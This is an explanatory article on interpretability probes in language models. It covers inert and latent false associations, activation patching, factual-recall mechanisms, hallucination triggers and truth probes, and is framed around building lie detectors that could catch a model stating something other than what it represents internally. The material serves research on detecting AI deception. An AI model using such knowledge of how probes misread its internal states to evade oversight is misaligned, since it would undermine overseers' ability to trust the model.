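# Inert false associations in language models and what belief probes read

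## What probes read, and what an inert false association is

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. In the process it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers train small separate classifiers, called probes, to recover information from them. Some probes recover grammar or the state of a board game. Others are meant to measure belief, meaning whether the model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give detecting deception as one reason to measure belief.

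Suppose that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in every phrasing anyone tries, but a probe on its internal numbers finds "Lyon" linked to "capital of France". The model might hold a false belief about France that it never voices. Or the link might be left over from the many sentences that mention France and Lyon together, and have no effect on what the model writes. Anyone who treated the probe's reading as the model's belief would have to conclude that the model lies whenever it answers "Paris". Whether probes lead to this mistake depends on what they read and on what it means for an association to be inert.

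### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. The prediction of the next word depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so anything that influences the answer must reach that vector.

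Attention and the MLPs add to a token's vector rather than replace it, and the running total is called the residual stream. At any layer, the residual stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the components have added up to that point (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An activation, written h below, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. The additive design matters for the Lyon case because an early component can add something that no later component uses, and a probe can still find it in the sum.

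### How to train a probe

A linear probe multiplies each component of the activation h by a weight from w, sums the results and adds a constant b, which gives the score w·h + b. If the score is above zero, the probe outputs one label, such as "true". Otherwise it outputs the other label. The probe's only input is the activation, so it has no access to the text.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates probe training with an English–French translation model. To test whether the model's first layer carries information about the language of the input, a researcher trains a probe to predict that language from the layer's activations. The probe's first predictions are guesses. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the error, and it continues until the error stops falling. If the final error is low enough, the language of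 the input is decodable from the layer.

The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With more than two labels, such as "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", the probe needs a set of weights for each. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use such a probe on residual-stream activations, after subtracting the training set's mean activation.

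A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues train a second probe on a control task, in which each word type gets a random label, and subtract its score from the real probe's. The same precaution applies here, because a probe that had learned "France goes with Lyon" from its own training labels would reveal nothing about the model.

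Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler recipe for truth. Their paper, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), calls it the mass-mean probe, and it involves no optimisation. Take the mean activation of a set of true statements, subtract the mean activation of a set of false ones, and use the difference as the weight vector:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The data are centred, so the probe needs no constant b. Marks and Tegmark use the difference of means for w to avoid a geometric problem with logistic regression. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. If a straight boundary can separate the data, logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts w away from the unrelated feature. The classification is good, but w no longer points along truth. For new data of the same kind as the training data, they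 also multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix to correct for the way the features vary together. This improves the decision boundary and leaves the original w available as the candidate direction for truth.

### Changing an activation to see what follows

A low error shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation during a run and watching the output. The simplest intervention replaces the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes its component along the unit vector v.

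Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define activation patching as copying part of a model's state from one input into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's own activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

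*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows that information can be readable from a model's activations yet have little effect on its accuracy. The study trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the current nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth direction did not reduce those models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. Further interventions suggested that attention takes in some of the depth information when it sets up this link, so calling that information "unused" may be too strong. Nesting depth is also a true property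 of the string, so the experiment bears on false associations only by analogy.

An intervention that doesn't change a model's outputs can be misleading, because the model may store the same information twice. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. If only one had happened, the house would still have burned down. Similarly, a second copy of "Lyon" elsewhere in the network could keep the outputs the same after the first copy is removed, making a working association look inert.

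An intervention that changes the output can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues build a network with three internal units that returns its input. For an input x the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1), and a patch replaces their component along the diagonal between the first two units with the component from an input of 3. The units become (2, 1, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 3. The output changes because the patch uses variation in the first unit to activate the second, but the result wrongly suggests that the diagonal normally carries the signal.

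Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who report the disagreement, attribute much of a related problem to how researchers train their interventions. When a method searches for the part of the state with the largest effect, copying that part often changes the output more than copying the entire state does. Most of the excess disappears when the training objective targets the effect the network itself produces. Large effects from such searches are therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the method found.

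### Inert and latent associations

A false association is inert, over a stated set of prompts, when three conditions hold:

- a probe can decode it from the model's activations;
- the attribute is false of the subject, as "Lyon" is false of France under "capital of";
- removing it changes no output on any prompt in the set.

The term "inert" appears in earlier work on image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes tokens that are "functionally inert" even though they contain decodable information. In a model that counts objects, a probe could read the count from the object tokens of the final layer, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction.

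The third condition is meaningless unless the set of prompts is specified. If removing the association between "Lyon" and the capital of France changes none of the model's answers to a thousand versions of the question, the association is inert over those thousand prompts. It may still cause the model to write "Lyon" when a prompt describes a French capital on the Rhône with a famous silk trade. An association that has no effect on ordinary prompts but determines the output on some others is called latent, and the first thousand results can't show whether an association is latent or inert on those other prompts too. The tester also has to define what counts as a change, because removing almost anything will shift some probabilities slightly.

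Makelov and colleagues formally define two properties close to inertness and latency. They call part of an activation causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. A part is dormant if swapping in values from a stated distribution of inputs barely changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially. Causal disconnection is stricter than inertness because it covers every possible value. Dormancy resembles latency, but it concerns unusual activation values rather than unusual prompts.

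Information inside a model can be strictly disconnected from its output, and simple algebra sometimes proves it. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 internal values and maps them to 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the internal values, three quarters of the total, therefore cannot affect the layer's output. A probe on the internal values could decode information from these dimensions even though it cannot affect the model's output on any prompt. This algebra gives no such guarantee for the residual stream, where the case for inertness rests on testing prompts.

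### Attribute probes and truth probes

The probe in the Lyon case is an attribute probe, which reads the attribute the model associates with a subject. A truth probe classifies a whole statement as true or false, and it usually reads a different token.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attribute probe called the attribute lens. For a given relation, such as "plays the instrument", the lens approximates the model's own computation with a linear map from the activation at the subject's last token to a vector that the model's output layer can turn into words. With a separate lens for each relation, several attributes can be read from the same activation. A lens can find the true attribute even when the model writes a false one, the reverse of the Lyon case. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, for instance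 that the capital of England is Oslo, the model GPT-J almost always repeated it, but the lens had the true attribute among its top three candidates for 71% of 11,891 such prompts.

Such a lens probably picks up something closer to association than to judgement. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) finds that a linear map works well for exactly the relations where the subject alone, in a neutral prompt, already evokes the answer. Anyone who has read about France associates it with Lyon to some degree.

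Truth probes mostly read activations at the end of the statement because, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains, the final token can attend to all the earlier ones. Marks and Tegmark chose the position by experiment. They ran a model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada", patched in activations from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured which patches pushed the model towards labelling the statement as true. The three groups of activations that did so were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Their truth probes read the second group.

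The choice of token to probe matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "The capital of France is Paris." and "The capital of France is Lyon." are identical until the final word, so the activation at "France" is the same in both. That activation can encode an association with Lyon, but not the truth value of either sentence.

A false attribute at "France" can disturb a truth probe only if attention carries some trace of it to the full stop by the layer that the probe reads. Transfers of this general kind seem to happen early. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) finds signs that, in GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, information from a sentence moves to its full stop within the first layers. But any particular item may not be transferred. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists flawed assumptions in the field, including that a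 factual signal from earlier in the sentence survives intact to the last token. The trace must also have a component along w. If it is orthogonal to w, the truth score doesn't change, even if an attribute probe can still clearly read "Lyon".

### A worked example

Two components are enough to show how an inert association could mislead a truth probe. Suppose that all true statements in the training data have the activation (1, 1) and all false ones (−1, −1). The mass-mean probe is then

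w = (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2)

and the threshold is 0, halfway between the two groups. Suppose further that the model, when someone asks it whether a statement is true, uses the first component only. It answers "true" if that component is positive, and the component's value is the margin of the answer.

The statement "The capital of France is Paris." is now at (1, −2). Its first component is the same as that of any true statement, and its second contains the trace of "Lyon".

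| Activation | Probe score | Probe reads | Model's margin | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, true: (1, 1) | 4 | true | 1 | true |
| Training, false: (−1, −1) | −4 | false | −1 | false |
| New statement: (1, −2) | −2 | false | 1 | true |
| New statement, second component removed: (1, 0) | 2 | true | 1 | true |

The model outputs "true" but the probe's reading is "false", so a lie detector would report a lie. Removing the second component moves the probe's reading from −2 to +2 but changes neither the model's answer nor its margin, so the component was inert.

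Logistic regression on the same four numbers also gives the two components equal weight, so the training method is not the cause. Both components separate true from false without error in the training data, so a probe with weights (2, 0), which matches the model, is as accurate there as one with weights (0, 2), which ignores everything the model uses. More statements of the same kind would not help to tell these probes apart. That requires an intervention or a statement on which the components disagree.

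The trace's size and direction also affect the score. If the trace were weaker and put the statement at (1, −0.5), the score would be 1, which is lower than the usual 4 but still classified as "true". If the trace lay along a third component on which true and false training statements did not differ, the mass-mean weight there would be zero and the score would be the usual 4. An inert association can therefore make this probe misclassify a statement only through a component that differed between true and false statements in the training data.

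The same association becomes latent if the margin equals the first component on ordinary prompts but the sum of both components on a few unusual ones. On those few, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the model answers "false". The probe's score of −2, read as a prediction that the model will answer "false", would be wrong on every ordinary prompt and right on the unusual ones.

The example shows that the error is possible, but not how common it is. The main condition for the error does occur in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe's direction need not be the ones the model uses.

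## How false attributes are stored and what makes them surface

When a model processes "The capital of France is", its early layers add many facts about France to the activation at "France", most of them unrelated to capitals. Later layers extract the one needed to complete the prompt. The others stay in the activation, where a probe can find them, so they are a likely source of false attributes that a model carries but never outputs.

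### Enrichment and extraction

Mor Geva and colleagues described this sequence in 2023, and most later work on factual recall builds on their account. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* summarises it in three stages. First, the MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the activation at the subject's last token. Which attributes they add depends largely on the subject's name and little on the words before it. The model then passes information about the relation, such as "capital of", to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) extract the requested attribute from the subject and write it to that position, where the model predicts the next word.

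Hernandez and colleagues give the example of Miles Davis. By the middle layers, the activation at his name contains both the fact that he played the trumpet and the fact that he was born in Alton, Illinois. The model uses only the first fact to complete the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", but it would use the second to answer a question about his origins.

"Lyon" can be present at "France" in the same way. It is a true attribute of France under the relation "has the city" and a false one under "capital of". An attribute probe for capitals that finds Lyon may therefore have detected a fact and assigned it to the wrong relation, even if the model has learned nothing false.

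### Linear maps from subjects to attributes

The linear map behind the attribute lens is called a linear relational embedding. Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model produces the answer. For a given relation,

o ≈ βWs + b

where W is a matrix, b is a vector and β is a number greater than 1. Hernandez and colleagues did not train W on labelled answers. They took eight example subjects and computed the model's Jacobian for each, which is the matrix that describes how much each component of o changes when a component of s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight matrices, and b is the average of what is left over, o − Ws. The factor β corrects for the averaged map's tendency to underestimate how strongly the output responds.

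The researchers measure a linear map's faithfulness by how often it gives the same first token as the full model on new subjects. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. For "company CEO", no linear method got above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The model evidently stores some attributes in a form that a linear map cannot recover, so failing to find a false attribute with a linear lens is weak evidence that there is none.

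The same map can be run backwards to edit the model. To make it answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues add to his activation the vector

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the output activation for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. (In practice they use an approximate inverse, because W is hard to invert exactly.) When they tuned the settings for these edits, relations with more faithful maps also had more successful edits, with a correlation of 0.84. For those relations, the model does seem to use the directions that the map reads. The result says less about an attribute that the map ranks second or third, because the edit installs a new answer and does not test what happens when an idle one disappears.

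The attribute lens can apply such a map to any activation in a run. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports and a lens for universities both found strong candidates in the same activations, though the prompt asked for neither. (Bradley, a former US senator, played basketball and studied at Princeton.)

Hernandez and colleagues tried to get GPT-J to repeat falsehoods using two equally large sets of prompts, one that stated the falsehood twice and one that stated it once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". The table gives the share of prompts in each set where the true attribute ranked first or in the top three.

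| Prompts | True attribute ranked | In the model's output | In the attribute lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | first | 2% | 54% |
| Falsehood repeated | in the top three | 41% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | first | 3% | 63% |
| "Repeat exactly" | in the top three | 25% | 78% |

An attribute can thus be the strongest candidate at the subject even when the model outputs a different one. In this experiment, the attribute the model did not output is the true one, so the result applies to false associations only by analogy. The experiment also does not show that the true attribute was inert. It was among the model's three most probable answers in 41% of the repetition prompts, and the researchers did not remove it to see whether the probabilities would change.

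### What a name evokes without a question

An attribute lens requires the researcher to choose a relation. The entity lens, which *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* introduced in October 2026, does not. It places the subject in a neutral prompt of the form "France is known for" and reads out whatever the model is ready to produce. In the simpler of its two versions, the readout is

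mean(Jᵢ)·s

where s is the subject's activation and the Jacobians Jᵢ come from other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, use the name "Entity Lens" for a different tool, which recovers an entity's name and not its attributes.) This lens is the source of the finding that linear maps work well where the subject alone evokes the answer. Over 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens's score and the maps' faithfulness was between 0.42 and 0.77 in seven models.

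The lens returned some false attributes. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a closely related word. The researchers trace this to Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing services. For the star rho01 Cnc, the lens returned "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. The last few tokens of a name seem to determine which entity the model represents. This is consistent with Morand and colleagues, who could reconstruct the full name of at most 65% of entities from the activation at the last token alone. If that activation lacks part of the name, it can carry a namesake's attributes instead.

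These cases are closer to the Lyon example than the baited prompts are, because a false attribute can be decoded from an ordinary mention of the subject. They meet the first two conditions for an inert false association. Whether they meet the third is unknown, because the researchers did not remove "whistleblower" from Thommessen's activation and then check the model's answers.

Another of their experiments used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model named both cities correctly. In Australia, for example, Sydney is larger than Canberra, so Sydney is an obvious wrong answer to a question about the capital. The researchers split each linear map into the constant b and the subject-dependent part βWs. When they combined the constant for "capital" with the subject part for "largest city", the mixed map still named 12 capitals, as many as the original map.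 The constant alone named none. The reverse combination named 8 largest cities, compared with 12 for the original "largest city" map. The model apparently uses much the same information about a country to answer both questions, and the relation determines which city it names. But this result concerns the linear approximation, which gets 10 of the 22 capitals wrong even without mixing.

### Selecting one attribute from a sum

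Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a mechanism for this selection. In their theory, a subject's vector is a superposition of its attributes, a sum from which each can still be recovered. The MLP lets through the attribute for the relation in the prompt and blocks the rest, but does not store the facts itself. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recall R attributes for each of N subjects in this way, using vectors whose length grows only as R log N.

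A small example, simpler than their construction, shows how an attribute can be readable and yet do nothing. Write Paris as (1, 0) and Lyon as (0, 1), and give France one block of numbers for each of two relations:

France = (1, 0 | 0, 1)

The first block holds the answer to "capital" and the second holds the answer to "historic centre of the silk trade". For a question about the capital, the selector subtracts 1 from each number in the silk block, replaces any negative result with zero and adds the two blocks. The silk block becomes (0, 0), and the sum is (1, 0), or Paris. A probe on France's vector would always find Lyon, but Lyon doesn't affect the answer to the capital question.

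Now suppose the selector is weaker and subtracts only 0.4. The silk block becomes (0, 0.6) and the sum is (1, 0.6). The model still answers "Paris", but anything else in the prompt that adds more than 0.4 to Lyon will change the answer. An association that the selector only partly removes, like this one, is latent.

Ravfogel and colleagues found both situations in small transformers that they trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With vectors of 128 numbers or more, the models learned every fact, and a separate linear map for each relation could read nearly all the attributes from the subject's vector. The selector also generalized to new facts. When the researchers froze the trained MLP and built new subject vectors for those facts, the MLP recalled a substantial share of them.

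When the vectors were too short for 16 relations (24 to 48 numbers), the selector failed as predicted. Between 78% and 84% of the errors gave an attribute that belonged to the right subject under the wrong relation, such as "Lyon" for the capital of France, compared with 0.37% by chance. At 48 numbers, the models divided their probability almost evenly between the correct attribute and the subject's other attributes. In models with frozen random subject vectors, which have to store the facts in their other weights, these mix-ups made up a much smaller share of the errors (39%, compared with 84% at similar accuracy).

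It is less certain whether large models work this way. In five pretrained models, the researchers could decode attributes linearly from the subject's activation, most accurately in layers between about half and four fifths of the way through the network. They did not intervene on those models, so the evidence that they contain a selector is only correlational.

### Associations at words that have no bearing on the answer

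Enrichment also happens at tokens other than the subject of the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant sentences before factual prompts, for example "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". In all five models tested, the MLP layers wrote words associated with the irrelevant token at that token's position, just as they wrote Germany's attributes at "Germany". The extra sentence had almost no effect on the attributes at "Germany".

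Certain attention heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, along with content associated with those words. Kukreja and colleagues removed an associated component from these heads' output, which is the kind of test needed to show that an association is inert. The correct answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) changed by no more than 0.024 in any model, where the logits were between about 13 and 19. This is only weak evidence that the association is inert, because the removal hardly reduced the associated content that the researchers were measuring, and in Mistral-7B it did not reduce it at all.

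In the researchers' running example, a longer irrelevant sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3, nearly as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich, which lowered it by 2.6. This happened because a small group of heads attended less to the question and so contributed less support for the right answer. The part of their output that came from the irrelevant text had almost no direct effect on the correct answer's score. Blocking attention to the irrelevant text in about ten heads per model recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks.

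A probe could therefore find stray associations in the same runs where accuracy falls, even though the associations don't cause the fall. The associations in this study were out of place rather than false, since computers do go with computing words, so the study applies to the Lyon case only by analogy.

### A false memory that the full model overrides

The experiments so far do not show whether a model can contain a false association strong enough to produce a wrong answer and still answer correctly because something else overrides it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, come close to showing that this can happen for words in a list.

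Hybrid language models keep two records of the text they have processed. The attention cache has a separate entry for every earlier token, which later tokens can look up. The recurrent state compresses all the earlier text into a fixed number of values. The researchers gave hybrid models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket", a design that psychologists use to induce false memories in people. They then deleted one record and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had been in the list, which it had not. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered yes.

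| Model | Both records | Recurrent state only | Attention cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 29% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 72% | 32% |

No model made the mistake with both records in place, but all of them did with only the recurrent state, in some cases nearly always. When asked about an unrelated word instead, models with only the recurrent state wrongly said yes at most 18% of the time, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result. The recurrent state seems to retain the topic of the list but not which words were in it.

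In the two smaller Qwen models and the smallest Falcon, the attention cache alone was enough to reject the word in at least 95% of cases, which suggests that it overrides the false association. In the other three models, the attention cache alone produced many wrong answers, as did the other record alone, but the full models produced none, so the correct answer must depend on the two records together.

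Qwen3.5-4B comes closest to the definition of inertness. Deleting its recurrent state, including the false association, left the rate of wrong answers at zero. But the deletion removed much more than the association, and it lowered the rate at which the model correctly recognised words from the list from 97% to 71%. Afendulev and colleagues add that a model with one record missing is operating under unusual conditions, which may itself cause some of the errors. They elicited the association with a question and did not train probes, so the study doesn't establish that a probe would find "sleep" in the full model. A list the model has just processed also differs from a fact it learned in training.

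### How a short cue loses to a popular pattern

The override can fail, and two research groups have tried to specify when. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model can produce false statements even if all its training data is true. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" is so strongly associated with him that it outweighed "singer".

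They study pairs of facts that share most of their wording. The training data contain m statements of the popular kind and n of the rare kind, and only a few distinguishing words tell the two apart. Hallucination in this setting means that the model gives the popular answer to the rare prompt. The relative hallucination rate R is the probability of that error divided by the probability that the model gives the popular answer where it is correct. Three variables affect R:

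- relative popularity, P = m/n;
- relative length, L, which is the number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the number in the distinguishing words;
- model size, S.

For "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is one token and the shared words are six, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic data, changed one variable at a time and found that R rose with the logarithm of each:

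R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the values with subscript c are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the β in the linear map). Because the relation is logarithmic, raising the popularity ratio from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much to the rate as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since R would eventually imply a probability above 1. The experiments covered popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1 and models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Within that range, the law with constants fitted to synthetic data predicted the hallucination rates of models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks well, with an average relative error of 8.0%.

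A user can make an inert false association surface by lengthening the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened. The model correctly answered 0%, but when they described the box's contents at greater length, still mentioning that the cat was dead, it answered 50%, as in the standard puzzle. The model associated the box with "50%" in both cases, but this association determined the answer only when "dead" was a small part of a long prompt.

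A similar conflict arises when an instruction goes against a familiar phrase, as in a request to complete "Actions speak louder than" with a word other than "words". On the proverbs in MemoTrap, a benchmark of such conflicts, Llama-2-7b-chat was correct 28.8% of the time. The researchers then changed the way the model chooses its next word. They located the words that the model was neglecting, masked them and compared the two sets of probabilities, scoring each candidate word y by

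log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | masked prompt)

This favours words that depend on the neglected part of the prompt, and it raised accuracy to 41.9%. In at least some of the failures, therefore, the instruction had affected the model's probabilities, but the familiar ending had affected them more.

### How associations add up

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give a more general account, in which overshadowing is one case. Their unit is the subsequence, a set of tokens that occur in order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s̃ in the prompt and a piece of output õ is

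Ψ(õ, s̃) = log [ P(õ | s̃ in the prompt) / P(õ) ]

This is positive if the subsequence makes the output more likely than usual and zero if it makes no difference. If the subsequences in a prompt act independently, their effects add up:

log P(õ | prompt) = log P(õ) + the sum of Ψ(õ, s̃) over all subsequences s̃ in the prompt

When a true and a false answer are about equally common overall, the model gives the false one if its associations have the larger sum. In the researchers' example, the model must name a successful singer born in New York. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for that film. He was not born in New York, and the added sentence denies any connection with the film, but the association still adds to the sum.

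The same arithmetic shows how the link between France and Lyon could have no effect on the model's answer to one prompt but determine its answer to another. The numbers below are invented.

| Source of association | Ordinary question | Question that mentions the Rhône and silk |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital" and "France" → Paris | 6 | 6 |
| "France" → Lyon | 2 | 2 |
| "Rhône" and "silk" → Lyon | 0 | 5 |
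| Total for Lyon | 2 | 7 |
| Answer | Paris | Lyon |
| Answer without "France" → Lyon | Paris | Paris |

Removing the association between France and Lyon doesn't change the answer to the ordinary question. On the other question, removing it lowers Lyon's total from 7 to 5, and the answer changes from Lyon to Paris. The association has the same strength in both columns, so the difference comes from the rest of the prompt.

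Independence is a simplification, since "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" overlap, and Sun and colleagues offer this part of their argument as intuition, not proof. Their experiments test whether the same false output returns when the subsequences thought to trigger it appear in otherwise different prompts, as it should if the argument is right. For each hallucination, they searched for the prompt tokens most strongly associated with the false output. They kept half of the prompt's tokens and replaced the rest in four ways, including with random tokens. The hallucination returned in 46.5% of the new prompts for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for the smaller OLMo-7B. When the tokens were chosen by the best standard attribution method, which scores how much each token matters in the original prompt, the hallucination returned in only 19.8% and 27.5%.

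Some triggers still produced the same error when they appeared in unrelated text. GPT-4o had misidentified a paper from its web link as the one that introduced Adam, a well-known training algorithm. It made the same mistake when a similar link followed a sentence about a quirky cat in an enchanted garden.

The triggers also reflect the training data. For OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, the researchers measured how often documents that contained a trigger also contained the false output. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination. Many documents that mention France also mention Lyon, so a model could learn that association from accurate text.

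### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a researcher removes a false association from a model, and none of the model's answers change on n randomly drawn prompts. If the association affected the answers to a share p of such prompts, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a thousand unchanged answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an effect on up to 0.3% of prompts, or 3,000 a day for a service that handles a million such prompts daily.

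Even this bound holds only for prompts like those in the sample. Work on overshadowing and subsequences indicates that false attributes surface in response to specific triggers, either a long description that outweighs a short qualifier or a few words that favour the same wrong answer.

A better test would look for triggers deliberately. The search by Sun and colleagues starts from a false output that has already occurred, but this test would start from an attribute that a probe has found and the model has never produced. The tester would have to build prompts around words that co-occur with the attribute in the training data, lengthen those prompts while keeping the qualifier that rules out the attribute short, and repeat the removal on each prompt. Without such a search, an attribute may seem inert only because no prompt in the set contained its trigger.

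## The view that a decodable truth signal is a belief

On one view, a model believes a statement when its activations represent the statement as true, even if the belief never affects the model's output. A probe that recovers the representation has then found the belief, and a researcher doesn't need to search for triggers. Human memory gives this view some support. Someone who remembers a childhood telephone number believes that it was the family's number, even if nobody ever asks about it again. If a human belief can go unused for decades, then an association that changes none of a model's answers may still be a belief, and its lack of effect does not by itself rule that out.

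The view that believing something consists in storing a representation of it is roughly what philosophers call representationalism. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which favours a rival theory, calls it "probably the dominant model of belief" in recent academic philosophy. There is also a practical reason to look inside the model. Levinstein and Herrmann, who doubt that the early probes found beliefs, point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that a model's reports of what it believes are unreliable. A lie is a statement that departs from what the speaker believes, so a lie detector needs some measure of belief other than the statement.

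### From a classifier to a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to label statements as true or false from a model's activations. They took successful classification as a sign of knowledge, as their paper's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, shows. But because the classifier learned from labelled statements, it could have picked up any feature that correlated with the labels. Marks and Tegmark note that it did not generalize to statements containing "not".

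Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researcher writes out a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and runs the model on both versions. A linear probe followed by the logistic function turns the two activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

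[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.

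After training, the probe outputs "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised method missed much of the decodable information.

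Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a prefix of wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it. This result fits their description of the probe's target as internal "beliefs" or "knowledge" independent of the model's output. However, they note that the model behaved similarly when the questions in the prefix had correct answers, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unfamiliar rather than because the model imitated its errors.

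The paired design gives some protection against stray associations because the probe answers "yes" exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Suppose mentioning France leaves a trace of Lyon in both activations, and this lowers both scores by the same amount before the logistic function. Both probabilities fall, but their order and the probe's answer stay the same. This protection fails if the trace interacts with the answer word. If a link between France and Lyon makes "Is Lyon the capital of France? Yes" look true and the "No" version look false, the two probabilities satisfy both terms of the loss and the probe's answer is wrong.

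### Shifting activations along the truth direction

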